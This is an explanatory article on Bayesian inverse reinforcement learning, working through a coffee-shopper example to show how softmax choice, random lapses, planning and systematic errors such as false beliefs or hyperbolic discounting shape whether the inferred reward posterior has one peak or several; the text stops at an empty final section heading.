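# Inferring Rewards from Suboptimal Behaviour: Posteriors with Several Modes

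## What it means to infer a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring what an agent (a person, animal or machine) wants from a record of what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which gives each state or action a number for how much the agent wants it, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts from the behaviour and infers the reward function. Sometimes the reward itself is of interest. Amin and Singh (2016) mention a psychologist studying what motivates a mouse and a marketer who wants to know what an offer is worth to a visitor in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In other cases a machine has to act for someone, and writing down by hand everything that person cares about is often infeasible, as Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026)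 note in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Agents also make mistakes, which are not labelled in the record of their behaviour. An observer has to judge which actions were mistakes, and different judgements lead to different inferred rewards. Several distinct accounts of what the agent wants can therefore explain the behaviour well.

### The parts of a decision problem

A shopper passes a shop that sells jars of coffee at a price that changes from day to day. The *state* is everything about her situation that bears on her choice, here the day's price and whether she still needs a jar. Her *actions* are to buy or to walk away. A *transition* rule gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. Her reward function gives v minus the price if she buys and 0 if she walks away, where v is what a jar is worth to her. The adjustable numbers in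 a reward function are its *reward parameters*, and v is the only one here. A *discount* factor, gamma, lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward tomorrow counts gamma times as much as the same reward today. These parts make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of choice over time. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each state, such as "buy whenever the price is below 5".

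The *Q-value* of an action is the expected total discounted reward of taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose that v is 10, today's price is 8, gamma is 0.9 and the shopper needs just one jar. Tomorrow, the shop's last day, the price will be 2 or 8 with equal probability. Buying now has a Q-value of 10 − 8 = 2. Walking away earns nothing today, but tomorrow she will buy at either price and gain 8 or 2, an average of 5. Walking away therefore has a Q-value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. She should walk away, although buying has the higher immediate reward. As Van Roy (2025) explains in the lecture notes *Value Functions*, an action also influences the agent's future opportunities for earning reward.

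The same arithmetic shows why an observer needs a model of the agent's surroundings. An observer who didn't know tomorrow's prices would see her walk away at 8 and conclude that a jar is worth less than 8 to her. If the observer did know them, they could conclude only that it is worth less than 35, the value at which buying now and waiting are equally good.

A simpler shop is enough for most purposes. In it, the shopper can use a new jar every day, and today's choice has no effect on tomorrow. The future then adds the same amount to both Q-values, so the Q-value of buying minus that of refusing is v minus the price. An observer sees her buy at 8 and, on another day, refuse at 2. If she never made mistakes, the purchase would mean that v is at least 8, and the refusal would mean that v is at most 2. Both can't be true, so if v stayed the same, at least one of the choices was a mistake.

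### The inverse problem and its many answers

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, gave the problem its present name, inverse reinforcement learning. As Ramachandran and Amir (2007) restate it in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the observer must determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of the agent's behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. Control engineers had studied essentially the same problem since Kalman's work of 1964, calling it inverse optimal control.

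In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. A policy is optimal for a reward function exactly when, in every state, the action it picks has a Q-value at least as high as that of any other action. Typically a large set of reward functions meets this condition, a problem that Ng and Russell called degeneracy.

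The simplest member of that set is a constant reward. If every state gives the same reward c, then any policy collects c + gamma × c + gamma² × c + ... = c / (1 − gamma). Every policy is therefore optimal, including the one the observer saw. A shopper who cared about neither coffee nor money could buy at 8 and refuse at 2 without making a mistake, so a perfect fit to the record doesn't prove that a reward function is right. Writing her reward as "v minus the price" excludes this case, but only by assuming that money matters to her.

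Amin and Singh also point out that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The first is a change of units, like counting in cents instead of dollars, and the second is like income the agent receives whatever it does. Two reward functions that differ in more than these ways can also both make the observed policy optimal in the one environment where the observer watched the agent.

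More data of the same kind may not help identify the reward. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) generated a random reward function, computed the best policy for it in a setting that favours some randomness, and then searched for a reward that would explain this policy. The search used the complete policy and the exact transition probabilities, so there was no sampling error. It found a reward whose best policy closely matched the original policy, but such a match does not determine the original reward. The ambiguity also arises when the agent is imperfect. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) calls the rewards that fit a policy the "feasible set", and treats the problem as ill-posed for optimal agents and for two standard kinds of noisy agent.

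Ng and Russell dealt with degeneracy by adding a rule of thumb that favours the reward function that most clearly separates the observed policy from other policies. This yields a single answer, but the final choice is based on the rule of thumb rather than the evidence.

### Bayesian IRL

Ramachandran and Amir proposed keeping all the candidate rewards and assigning a probability to each. In their motivating example, an expert keeps returning to a state A, where its usual action leads back to A with probability 0.4 and to B and C with probability 0.3 each. The expert may value A itself, or it may value B or C and return to A as a way to get there. The behaviour supports all three explanations, and reporting only one would hide the others.

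Bayesian IRL, which returns a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one, needs two ingredients. The *prior*, P(R), is the probability that the observer gives to a reward function R before seeing any behaviour. The *likelihood*, P(D | R), is the probability of the observed behaviour D if R were the agent's reward. Bayes' rule combines them into the *posterior*, the distribution over reward functions after the observer has taken the behaviour into account:

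P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D)

The denominator P(D) is the same for every R and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The environment's transition probabilities are also the same for every R, so they cancel, as Bajgar and colleagues explain.

The prior expresses what the observer knows about the rewards before seeing any behaviour. An observer who knows nothing about them can spread probability evenly between a lowest and a highest value. When most states probably have little reward, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a bell-shaped or sharply pointed prior centred on zero. For tasks with a goal, they suggest a prior concentrated at both ends of the scale, since a few states will have high rewards and the rest little or none.

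The likelihood requires an *error model*, an assumed link from rewards to actions that includes how the agent goes wrong. The usual one in Bayesian IRL is *softmax choice*, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of beta times its Q-value:

P(a | s) = exp(beta × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(beta × Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the agent in state s. The number beta, called the *rationality coefficient*, sets how reliably the agent picks better actions. Some papers write it as alpha, including Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016). *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, as that paper is titled, describes preference inference as inverting a model of how people choose.

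Suppose a jar is worth 9 to the shopper and costs 8, so the Q-value of buying it is 1 higher than that of not buying it. With only these two actions, the formula gives buying a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−beta × 1)).

| beta | Probability of buying | Refusals to expect in 100 such offers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 27 |
| 5 | 0.99 | fewer than 1 |

When beta is zero, the shopper chooses between the two options at random. As beta grows, she comes closer to always choosing the better one, and a negative beta would describe someone who prefers the worse one. Her choice probabilities depend only on beta multiplied by the gap between the Q-values, so a softmax agent makes mistakes more often when the gap is small than when it is large. That is a substantial assumption about people, and it is absent from other error models.

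An observer can reverse this calculation to infer v from the shopper's choices. Suppose the observer takes beta to be 1, considers only two values for v, 7 and 9, and sees her buy at 8. The purchase had a probability of 0.73 if v is 9 and 0.27 if v is 7. If the observer thought the two values equally probable beforehand, these are also their posterior probabilities. If she buys at 8 again, the observer multiplies the likelihoods, assuming that her policy stays fixed and that her choices are independent given her reward. The probability that v is 9 rises to 0.88. No finite number of purchases can raise it to 1, because under softmax choice they could all be mistakes.

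The denominator of the formula is a sum that changes with the reward function, so an observer who compares two rewards has to calculate it for each. Ramachandran and Amir abbreviate it to a constant and merge it with the constant of the posterior, while Bajgar and colleagues write out the dependence on the reward explicitly. If the denominator were left out, adding 1 to every reward would make any record look more probable, even though it would not change the agent's choices.

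### Humps, ridges and separate peaks

A *mode* is a local peak of the posterior, a reward function more probable than those around it. Less probable rewards lie between it and any other peak. Two posteriors can be equally spread out but have different numbers of modes.

Suppose the shopper buys at 4 and refuses at 6. With beta at 1 and an even prior, the posterior for v is a broad hump that peaks at 5, with 3 and 7 each about half as probable as 5. The observer is unsure only about how far v lies from a central value. Further choices at prices near 5 would narrow the hump.

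A ridge arises when the behaviour depends only on a combination of parameters. Suppose the shop sells coffee only with a mug, and the shopper's choices show that the pair is worth about 10 to her. Valuing the coffee at 9 and the mug at 1 fits her choices as well as the reverse, and so does every split in between. The posterior is high along a line of rewards that fit equally well and falls away on either side. A post on a statistics blog, *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* (2014), describes the typical symptom as a standard deviation of about 1 where the data are informative and 1,000 along the ridge, where the observer's conclusions come from the prior.

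Ridges can also mislead in less obvious ways. In *Unidentified*, a worked example in Bayesian statistics, the data determine only the sum of two parameters. Yet each parameter's standard deviation falls from 10 under the prior to 7.05 under the posterior, which looks as if the data were informative about each one separately.

When a posterior has separate peaks, the rewards between them explain the behaviour poorly. The shopper who buys at 8 and refuses at 2 may produce such a posterior. A jar is worth little to her if the purchase was her mistake, and a lot if the refusal was. A value of 5 would make both choices mistakes. Whether the posterior has two peaks depends on the error model, because under some models two moderate mistakes are more probable than one large one.

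The posterior's shape matters to anyone who acts on it. Suppose an assistant can buy the shopper a jar at 4 without asking her. If the posterior is a hump around 5 with a standard deviation of 1, buying gains her 1 on average, and any loss will usually be small. If v is instead either 9 or 1 with equal probability, buying still gains her 1 on average, but she either gains 5 or loses 3. Asking her first would raise the average gain to 2.5 with the two peaks, but only to about 1.08 with the hump. An assistant who knew only the average value, 5, could not tell these situations apart. A ridge does no harm while the shop sells coffee and mug as a pair, but becomes a problem once it sells them separately.

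On a road the stakes are higher. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, consider a robot car at a junction that must infer within a split second whether an oncoming driver will go straight or turn left. When the driver has only just entered the junction, a method that returns the single best-fitting objective may settle confidently on "straight", where an experienced human would stay cautious and allow for the turn. Averaging the two intentions would be no better, as it could yield a path that the driver would never take. (Jain and colleagues use "multi-modal" both for distributions with several peaks and for data from several kinds of sensor, such as cameras alongside position tracking. Only the peaks are at issue here.)

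Ramachandran and Amir already called the posterior in IRL "typically multimodal" in 2007. They therefore argued against the MAP estimate, the single reward function at which the posterior is highest, and recommended the mean as more representative. But for a shopper whose v is near 1 or near 9, the mean is 5, which is close to neither. They mentioned the several modes in passing and did not derive this claim from their softmax likelihood, although that likelihood matters a great deal in the shopper's case.

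## Why mistakes can produce several reward hypotheses

The shopper bought at 8 and refused at 2. This may leave an observer with one hypothesis about v or two, depending on how probable the error model makes large mistakes. Suppose that v lies between 0 and 10 and that the observer starts with a uniform prior over that range. The posterior then has the same shape as the likelihood.

### One hump under softmax choice

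With beta at 2, the softmax formula gives her two choices these probabilities:

P(buys at 8) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × (v − 8)))

P(refuses at 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(2 × (v − 2)))

The likelihood of v is the product of the probabilities of her two choices. If v is 5, each choice was a mistake that cost her 3 and had a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(6)), or 0.0025, so the product is about 6.1 in a million. If v is 0, refusing at 2 was right and had a probability of 0.98, but buying at 8 cost her 8 and had a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(16)), or about 0.11 in a million. The product is also about 0.11 in a million. It is the same if v is 10, where the refusal is the large mistake. A value of 5 is therefore about 55 times as probable as a value of 0 or 10.

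The hump is broad because the likelihood depends mostly on the total cost of her mistakes. Under softmax choice, a mistake that costs d has a probability of roughly exp(−2 × d) unless d is small, so multiplying the probabilities of two mistakes adds their costs. For any v between 2 and 8, the purchase cost her 8 − v and the refusal cost her v − 2, which add up to 6. One mistake of 5 and another of 1 are therefore nearly as probable as two mistakes of 3. Outside that range, she made only one mistake, but it cost more than 6, and the likelihood drops quickly. About 65% of the posterior lies between 3 and 7, compared with 40% of the prior.

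### Two peaks when she sometimes lapses

Now suppose that the shopper makes one choice in ten at random, perhaps because she is distracted. With two options, a random choice picks each half the time, so the probability of any choice becomes

0.9 × (softmax probability) + 0.1 × 0.5

Every action has a probability of at least 0.05, however bad it is. If v is 0, the purchase at 8 has a probability of 0.05 and the refusal at 2 has a probability of 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.05 = 0.93, so the likelihood is 0.047. If v is 5, each choice has a probability of 0.9 × 0.0025 + 0.05 = 0.052, so the likelihood is 0.0027. The ends are now 17 times as probable as the middle.

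| v | Likelihood under softmax choice (per million) | Likelihood with lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 0.0079 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 0.0027 |
| 7 | 5.4 | 0.0079 |
| 8 | 3.1 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.047 |

Only about 8% of the posterior now lies between 3 and 7. The observer has two hypotheses, one for each choice that may have been the lapse. A lapse is equally probable whether she loses 3 or 8 by it, so one big mistake is a much more probable explanation of the record than two moderate ones.

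The peaks in this example sit at the ends of the range only because the prior is even. Under a bell-shaped prior with mean 5 and standard deviation 3, they move inwards to about 1.4 and 8.6 but are still nearly seven times as high as the middle. Even if the shopper lapses only once in a thousand choices, the ends are about 56 times as probable as the middle. The size of the contradiction matters more. If she had bought at 6 and refused at 4, with one choice in ten made at random, the ends would be less than twice as probable as the middle, because softmax choice can easily produce two mistakes that cost 1 each.

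The error model with lapses also explains the record far better than softmax choice alone. Averaged over the prior, it makes her two choices about 5,600 times as probable. An observer who used softmax choice alone would have had a posterior with a single mode, but the low probability of her choices under that model would have been a good reason to doubt that posterior.

### Why inconsistent choices alone give one peak

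The single hump under softmax choice is not special to these two prices. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log P(a | s) = beta × Q(s, a) − log Σ exp(beta × Q(s, a′))

Suppose every Q-value is linear in the reward parameters, meaning that it is a sum of the parameters, each multiplied by a known number, plus a constant. The simple shop meets this condition, since buying is worth v minus the price. Under this condition, the first term is also linear. The second is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions, which is always convex (it curves upwards). Subtracting it from a linear term leaves a concave function, which curves downwards.

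When choices are independent, their log-likelihoods add, and a sum of concave functions is concave. If the logarithm of the prior is also concave, so is the logarithm of the posterior. On a straight line between any two rewards, a concave function never drops below the lower of its two end values, so the posterior cannot have separate peaks with a valley between them. For the shopper, a hundred purchases at 8 and a hundred refusals at 2 would only narrow the posterior's peak around 5.

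This result requires a fixed, positive beta and a log-concave prior, such as a uniform, Gaussian or Laplace prior. For tasks with a goal, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that is high at both ends of the reward scale. That prior is not log-concave and can add peaks to the posterior. Even when both conditions hold, the posterior can have a ridge or a flat top.

The parameters must also enter the reward linearly. *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* (Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) used a 6-by-6 grid in which an agent collects coins. The agent's reward rises along an S-shaped curve with the number of coins in a square, and two of the parameters set where the curve rises and how steeply. With 50 demonstrations, parameter settings that were far apart fitted equally well. They lead to the same optimal behaviour,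 so they are equivalent rewards rather than competing explanations of the agent's mistakes.

A similar result holds for maximum-entropy IRL, a widely used method that assigns probabilities to whole paths instead of single actions. A path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. If rewards are linear in the parameters, the log-likelihood is again a linear term minus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, this time over all possible paths. In *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, Dvijotham and Todorov (2010) proved the matching result, that the negative log-likelihood is convex in the costs, for a broader family of problems where the agent incurs a cost for steering a system away from the way it would move by itself. They also showed that maximum-entropy IRL is the special case in which the unsteered system is equally likely to move to any of its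 possible next states.

This path formula assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. As *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, a more general model, maximum causal entropy IRL, reduces to this formula when transitions are deterministic. In the general model, the log-probability of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, minus the value of the present state (leaving out discounting and a constant factor). When these log-probabilities are summed along a deterministic path, the value of each state after the first is added at one step and subtracted at the next. The sum is therefore the total reward minus the value of the starting state, and this difference is concave. When outcomes are random, the values no longer cancel, because each step adds the average value of the possible next states, while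 the following step subtracts the value of the state actually reached.

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) proved that the log-likelihood is concave when transitions are deterministic and gave a counterexample for random transitions. It has two states, x and y, and two steps. The agent starts in x, where action a always leads to y and action b leads to x or y with equal probability. At the second step, action a gives one reward in x and another in y, while b gives none. The observer sees the agent choose b, land in y and choose a. If the rewards for a are 2 in x and 4 in y, this record has a probability of 0.27. If they are −4 and 2, the probability is 0.23. Halfway between, at −1 and 3, it is only 0.19.

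That dip rules out concavity, but it does not prove that there are two peaks. Raising the payment in x always makes the gamble b more attractive and the record more probable. A path from one reward to the other can therefore avoid the dip by first raising the payment in x from −4 to 2, then raising the payment in y. Without concavity, a single peak is no longer guaranteed, but a second may or may not appear, depending on the case.

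### Planning ahead

An agent's Q-values are no longer linear in the reward when its choices affect what it can do later, which they did not in the simple shop.

Suppose the shopper already has a jar at home, and a second would be worth as much to her as the first. A shop across town sells jars for 8 and buys them back for 2, and the bus there costs 1. If she goes to buy a jar, she gains v − 8 − 1 = v − 9. If she goes to sell hers, she gains 2 − v − 1 = 1 − v. Both are linear in v. But the Q-value of boarding the bus is calculated as if she acts optimally afterwards, so it is the largest of v − 9, 1 − v and −1, where −1 is the result of going and doing nothing. The Q-value is therefore 1 when v is 0, −1 when v is between 2 and 8, and 1 again when v is 10.

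An observer knows only that the shopper boarded the bus. Under softmax choice with beta at 2 and no lapses, she boards with probability 0.88 if v is 0 or 10 and 0.12 if v is 5. The posterior has two peaks, and boarding is not a mistake at either. Even if she never made mistakes, the observer would be left with two separate ranges, v below 1 and v above 9. Watching what she does at the shop would show whether v is low or high.

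Choi and Kim proved in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that optimal Q-values are convex in the reward. This is because the expected total reward of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards, and the optimal Q-value is the maximum of these linear functions over all policies. The softmax log-likelihood is then one convex function minus another, which can have several peaks. Choi and Kim add that a search that climbs the posterior step by step may therefore stop at a local peak.

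*Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses a softmax likelihood based on optimal Q-values and describes the loss as convex whenever the reward function is linear. The bus trip is a counterexample, because its rewards are linear in v but the likelihood has two peaks. Ramachandran and Amir called the posterior "typically multimodal" even though they used a softmax likelihood. Their agent plans, so the concavity argument does not apply and several peaks are possible, though not necessarily typical.

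Planning also explains the ambiguity in their four-state example, in which the expert who keeps returning to A may value A, B or C. Only the expert's usual action in A has a random outcome. An expert who wants to be in B can do no better than keep returning to A and trying again, so it acts the same way as an expert who wants to be in A. These actions are optimal, so none of the ambiguity comes from mistakes.

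A posterior that covers three kinds of reward does not necessarily have three peaks. If the observer knows the expert's complete policy and that it is optimal, the rewards that fit must satisfy a set of linear inequalities, as Choi and Kim describe. If two rewards satisfy these inequalities, so does any weighted average of them. An expert who values A and B equally would therefore behave in the same way, and the rewards that fit form a single region. In the bus trip example, the rewards that fit formed two separate ranges because the observer saw only half of the plan.

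In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) found a similar ambiguity in a 3-by-3 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner. The top right corner is an exit that gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The square between them gives a reward of −30, so the agent should walk around it. They sampled the posterior over all nine rewards, using 50 demonstration steps and a bell-shaped prior for each square, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10. The posterior was mostly concentrated around the true values, but the exit's reward could be positive or mildly negative.

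An agent may head for an exit with a negative reward if staying in the grid is worse. Suppose every ordinary square gives a reward of −1 per step, the exit gives −5 and gamma is 0.9. An agent that wanders forever gets a total discounted reward of −1 / (1 − 0.9) = −10. One that walks the four steps around the bad square and leaves gets about −3.4 from the walk and −3.3 from the exit, or −6.7 in total. It therefore heads for the exit, just as it would if the exit's reward were positive. Bajgar and colleagues observed that the exit's reward can be negative only when other rewards are negative too. They report two explanations but not two separate peaks, which fits the argument about averages because a slightly good exit in a slightly unpleasant grid also explains the walk. This ambiguity, too, would remain if the agent were perfect.

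### Lapses and unknown facts about the agent

Lapses make the log-likelihood non-concave even when the agent doesn't plan. Under softmax choice, the log-probability of a mistake keeps falling as the mistake gets bigger. With lapses, it levels off at log 0.05, so the curve bends upwards as it rises from that level, then bends downwards.

Multiplying out the likelihood shows where the peaks come from. The observer doesn't know which of the shopper's two choices were lapses, so the likelihood is a sum over four cases:

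- If only the purchase was a lapse, the refusal was a real choice and v is probably low.
- If only the refusal was a lapse, the purchase was a real choice and v is probably high.
- If both were lapses, the record contains no information about v.
- If neither was, the result is the softmax hump around 5, whose weight here is tiny.

Each case has at most one peak, but the sum has two because the first two cases point in opposite directions. Ten choices would give 1,024 cases, although most would have little weight.

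Any other fact about the agent that the observer doesn't know can have the same effect. Suppose a shopper who never lapses but may misread price tags buys a jar priced at 8 and refuses another priced at 2. The observer thinks there is a 10% chance that she read the 8 as a 1, a 10% chance that she read the 2 as a 9, and an 80% chance that she read both correctly. If she thought the first jar cost 1, buying it and refusing the other at 2 suggests that she values a jar at about 1.5. If she thought the second cost 9, buying at 8 and refusing at 9 suggests a value of about 8.5. In either case, both choices may have been perfect given the prices she believed. With beta at 2, the posterior has a peak at each of these values, both more than 100 times as high as the posterior midway between them.

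People also offer such explanations when they watch others. In an experiment by Evans and colleagues, participants saw an agent's route past several places to eat and wrote down why it might have gone that way. They were told nothing about its preferences or whether its beliefs were accurate. Most explanations involved the agent's preferences, false beliefs or time inconsistency, where an agent's plans change as a temptation gets closer. Preferences and false beliefs ranked above time inconsistency. Each explanation suggests a different reward function for the same route.

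In *More Than Irrational* (2025), an observer estimates a simulated agent's cognitive limit, a number between 0 and 1, and updates the estimate after every action. The error fell by 90% within 45 steps and by 95% within 78. Limits of 0.4 and 0.6 were harder to identify, because agents with different limits can act alike.

An unknown fact can also produce a ridge instead of separate peaks. Doubling all rewards and halving beta leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, so an observer who doesn't know how reliably the agent chooses can't tell the two cases apart. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) calls this a multiplicative scale ambiguity and shows that it makes the parameters unidentifiable in competitive games. It does not arise for the shopper, because the prices set the scale of her reward, which falls by 1 for each extra unit of money she pays.

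Real applications can combine all of these complications. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) infers a language model's preferences together with how it turns them into choices. The choice rule allows for limited precision, a tendency to repeat earlier actions, lapses, and a mixture of planning to the end of the task and looking only one step ahead. Joint estimation carries uncertainty about the model's errors into the estimates of its preferences. But because the rule combines planning, lapses and unknown facts, its form doesn't guarantee that the posterior has a single peak.

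### Which ambiguities need a mistake

An observer can test whether an ambiguity comes from suboptimal behaviour by assuming that the agent has true beliefs and never errs, then checking whether the rival rewards still fit. Under that assumption, neither a low nor a high v fits both of the shopper's choices, so the posterior has two peaks only because she can lapse or misread a price. In the examples of the bus trip, the four states and the walk to the exit, the rival rewards still fit, so observing a more competent agent would not make the reward any clearer.

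Competence can make an observer's task harder. Suppose a perfect shopper sees a price of 5 every day and always buys. However long the record gets, the observer learns only that v is at least 5. The observer learns more from a softmax shopper with beta at 2 who buys on 73 days out of 100. That frequency corresponds to a gap of 0.5 between the Q-values, so v is about 5.5. The observer can infer from her mistakes how close the decision was, provided that the error model and beta are right.

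Several imperfect agents with the same reward can help in a similar way. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, studied observers who watch an optimal agent alongside others of differing skill, such as professional and amateur racing drivers. They proved that the extra agents can considerably shrink the set of rewards that fit. Suppose a perfect shopper buys at 2 and refuses at 8, so v lies between 2 and 8. A second shopper has the same tastes and never makes a mistake that costs more than 1. If she buys at 6, v must be at least 5, which halves the range. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) covers the harder case in which every agent is suboptimal.

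Systematic errors can also be informative. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Chan and colleagues that an observer who explicitly models a person's structured irrationality can infer the reward better than one who watches perfectly rational behaviour. The benefit depends on knowing what kind of errors the person makes.

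## Choosing a model of how the agent errs

When the shopper bought at 8 and refused at 2, the observer was left with one hypothesis under softmax choice, but two if the model also allowed for lapses. The observer therefore first has to choose an error model, which defines what counts as a mistake and how probable each mistake is. Depending on the model, the agent may err in the act of choosing, in its beliefs, in how it weighs the future or in how far it plans, and each model produces its own set of rival rewards.

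### Softmax over actions

Under softmax choice, any action with a lower Q-value than the best one is a mistake. Contradictory choices therefore produce a posterior with a single mode, and multiple modes usually arise because the agent plans ahead.

Economists use the same formula for people who make no mistakes. As Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the economists' models assume that the agent always picks the best action but knows things that the observer doesn't. The shopper's reward for buying would be v minus the price, plus a private shock, such as a guest coming for coffee. Her reward for refusing would include a separate shock. If both shocks are independent draws from an extreme value distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with scale 1/beta, she buys with exactly the softmax probability.

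Both readings give the same posterior for v, but the difference between them matters to anyone who wants to help her. An assistant should have bought the jar for her if she refused a good offer by mistake, but not if she refused because her bag was full.

When an agent plans ahead, the observer must also decide how the agent values its own future choices. Suppose that an action leads to a state where the agent will choose between rewards of 1 and 0, with beta at 1. Under the usual Q-value, that state is worth 1, its value if the agent acts optimally afterwards. The agents that Evans and colleagues model foresee their own noise, so they value the state at 0.73, the average reward over their softmax choices. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) use a "soft" value in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, log(exp(1) + exp(0)) = 1.31, which includes a bonus for having options.

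### Softmax over whole paths

Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, applies softmax to paths instead of actions:

P(path) = exp(beta × total reward of the path) / Σ exp(beta × total reward of each possible path)

In this model, a mistake is a path that earns less than the best one, whichever step went wrong. Mistakes alone still don't create separate peaks in the posterior when transitions are deterministic and rewards are linear.

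The path formula can distort the inferred reward. Suppose the shopper comes to a fork, with a shop on the left that has one jar and a shop on the right that has three, and any jar would gain her 1. Softmax on ordinary Q-values predicts that she turns left half the time. The path formula predicts that she turns left a quarter of the time, because only one of the four equally good paths goes left. If she actually turns left half the time, an observer who uses the path formula with beta at 1 will conclude that the jar on the left is worth log 3, or about 1.1, more than each of the others.

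### Lapses and bounded mistakes

In a model with lapses, the agent makes a fraction e of its choices at random. With n available actions, the probability of an action is

(1 − e) × (softmax probability) + e / n

The posterior can have a peak for each way of dismissing a few actions as lapses.

Lapses may come in runs, in which case extra data removes a false peak more slowly than if they were independent. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the sparse noise model that Zheng, Liu and Ni proposed in 2014 as autocorrelated, meaning that errors at different times are related. Suppose the shopper buys at 8 on two days in a row and refuses at 2 a week later, with beta at 2 and e at 0.1. If lapses are independent, v = 0 requires two of them and v = 10 only one, which makes 10 about 19 times as probable as 0. If a distracted spell always covers both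 days, v = 0 requires only one spell for both purchases, and 10 is only about twice as probable.

An observer who doesn't want to assign probabilities to mistakes can instead limit how much reward they lose. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* takes an upper bound on each agent's suboptimality, finds all the rewards that respect it, and keeps those that fit every agent. If no mistake costs the shopper more than 4, buying at 8 means that v is at least 4, and refusing at 2 means that it is at most 6. No value of v fits a bound of 2, and every value from 0 to 10 fits a bound of 8. This approach never gives the shopper two peaks, because it rules out the large mistakes that would produce them.

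### False beliefs and temptation

Evans and colleagues argue that human errors are often systematic. Someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit makes the same mistake each time, and an observer who assumes that errors are random will conclude that this person wants to smoke.

Two kinds of systematic error are false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. An agent with *false beliefs* assigns wrong probabilities to facts such as whether a restaurant is open, and chooses actions using the Q-values that would be correct if its beliefs were true. An agent with *hyperbolic discounting* multiplies a reward d steps away by 1 / (1 + k × d), where k sets how strongly it discounts. With k at 1 and d in days, it prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the delay reduces the value of the $110 to $55. But it also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, and reverses that preference when the 30th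 day arrives.

A *naive* agent doesn't foresee such reversals, while a *sophisticated* one does and plans around them. In one scenario, Alice, a naive agent, walks towards a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way. Suppose k is 1, a donut is worth 5 to her and the café 8, and the donut shop is three steps away and the café four. At the start, the donut counts for 5/4 = 1.25 and the café for 8/5 = 1.6, so she sets out for the café. At the donut shop's door, the donut counts for 5 and the café, one step further, for 8/2 = 4, so she goes in. Beth, a sophisticated agent, takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop.

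The observer infers all the unknowns at once: the value of each restaurant, the agent's beliefs, its type (no hyperbolic discounting, naive or sophisticated), k, and the softmax noise. Evans and colleagues gave each a uniform prior over a bounded range and calculated the joint posterior on a grid of values.

The posterior links the agent's desires to its other traits. Alice passed up a closer branch of the same donut chain, so her route is wasteful whichever food she prefers. Either her choices are very noisy, or she is naive and values the café somewhat more than the donut, which with the numbers above means between 6.25 and 10.

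Beth's route also passes a closed noodle shop. She may be avoiding temptation or choosing noisily, or she may want noodles and not know that the shop is closed. Her route suggests that noodles are worth a lot to her if she strongly believes the shop is open, but otherwise reveals nothing about their value.

In another scenario, the inferred preference depends on the error model. Over three episodes, an agent eats twice at the donut chain and once at the café, which it reaches by the long route that avoids temptation. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers donuts and treats the café trip as noise. The joint model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, leaving 0.41 for the rival explanation. The 0.59 rises if the prior makes high noise less probable.

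Evans and colleagues showed the same three episodes to 50 people, and 54% of them inferred that the agent preferred the café. An even split is within the reported margin of 7 percentage points, so this is weak evidence that people lean towards the café. But they clearly didn't just count visits, because that would have favoured donuts. In another experiment, 120 people saw the agent choose the café twice, then rated explanations of single later episodes. The highest-rated explanation was yielding to temptation in Alice's case and avoiding it in Beth's.

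People ranked time inconsistency lower when they had no such background, and the model matched this too. Evans and colleagues attribute the lower ranking to the narrow range of values under which a time-inconsistent agent takes these routes. The experiments show that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but they don't show that either set is correct, because the agents were fictional and had no true preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues call for better standards than human judgement.

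### Wrong beliefs about how the world works

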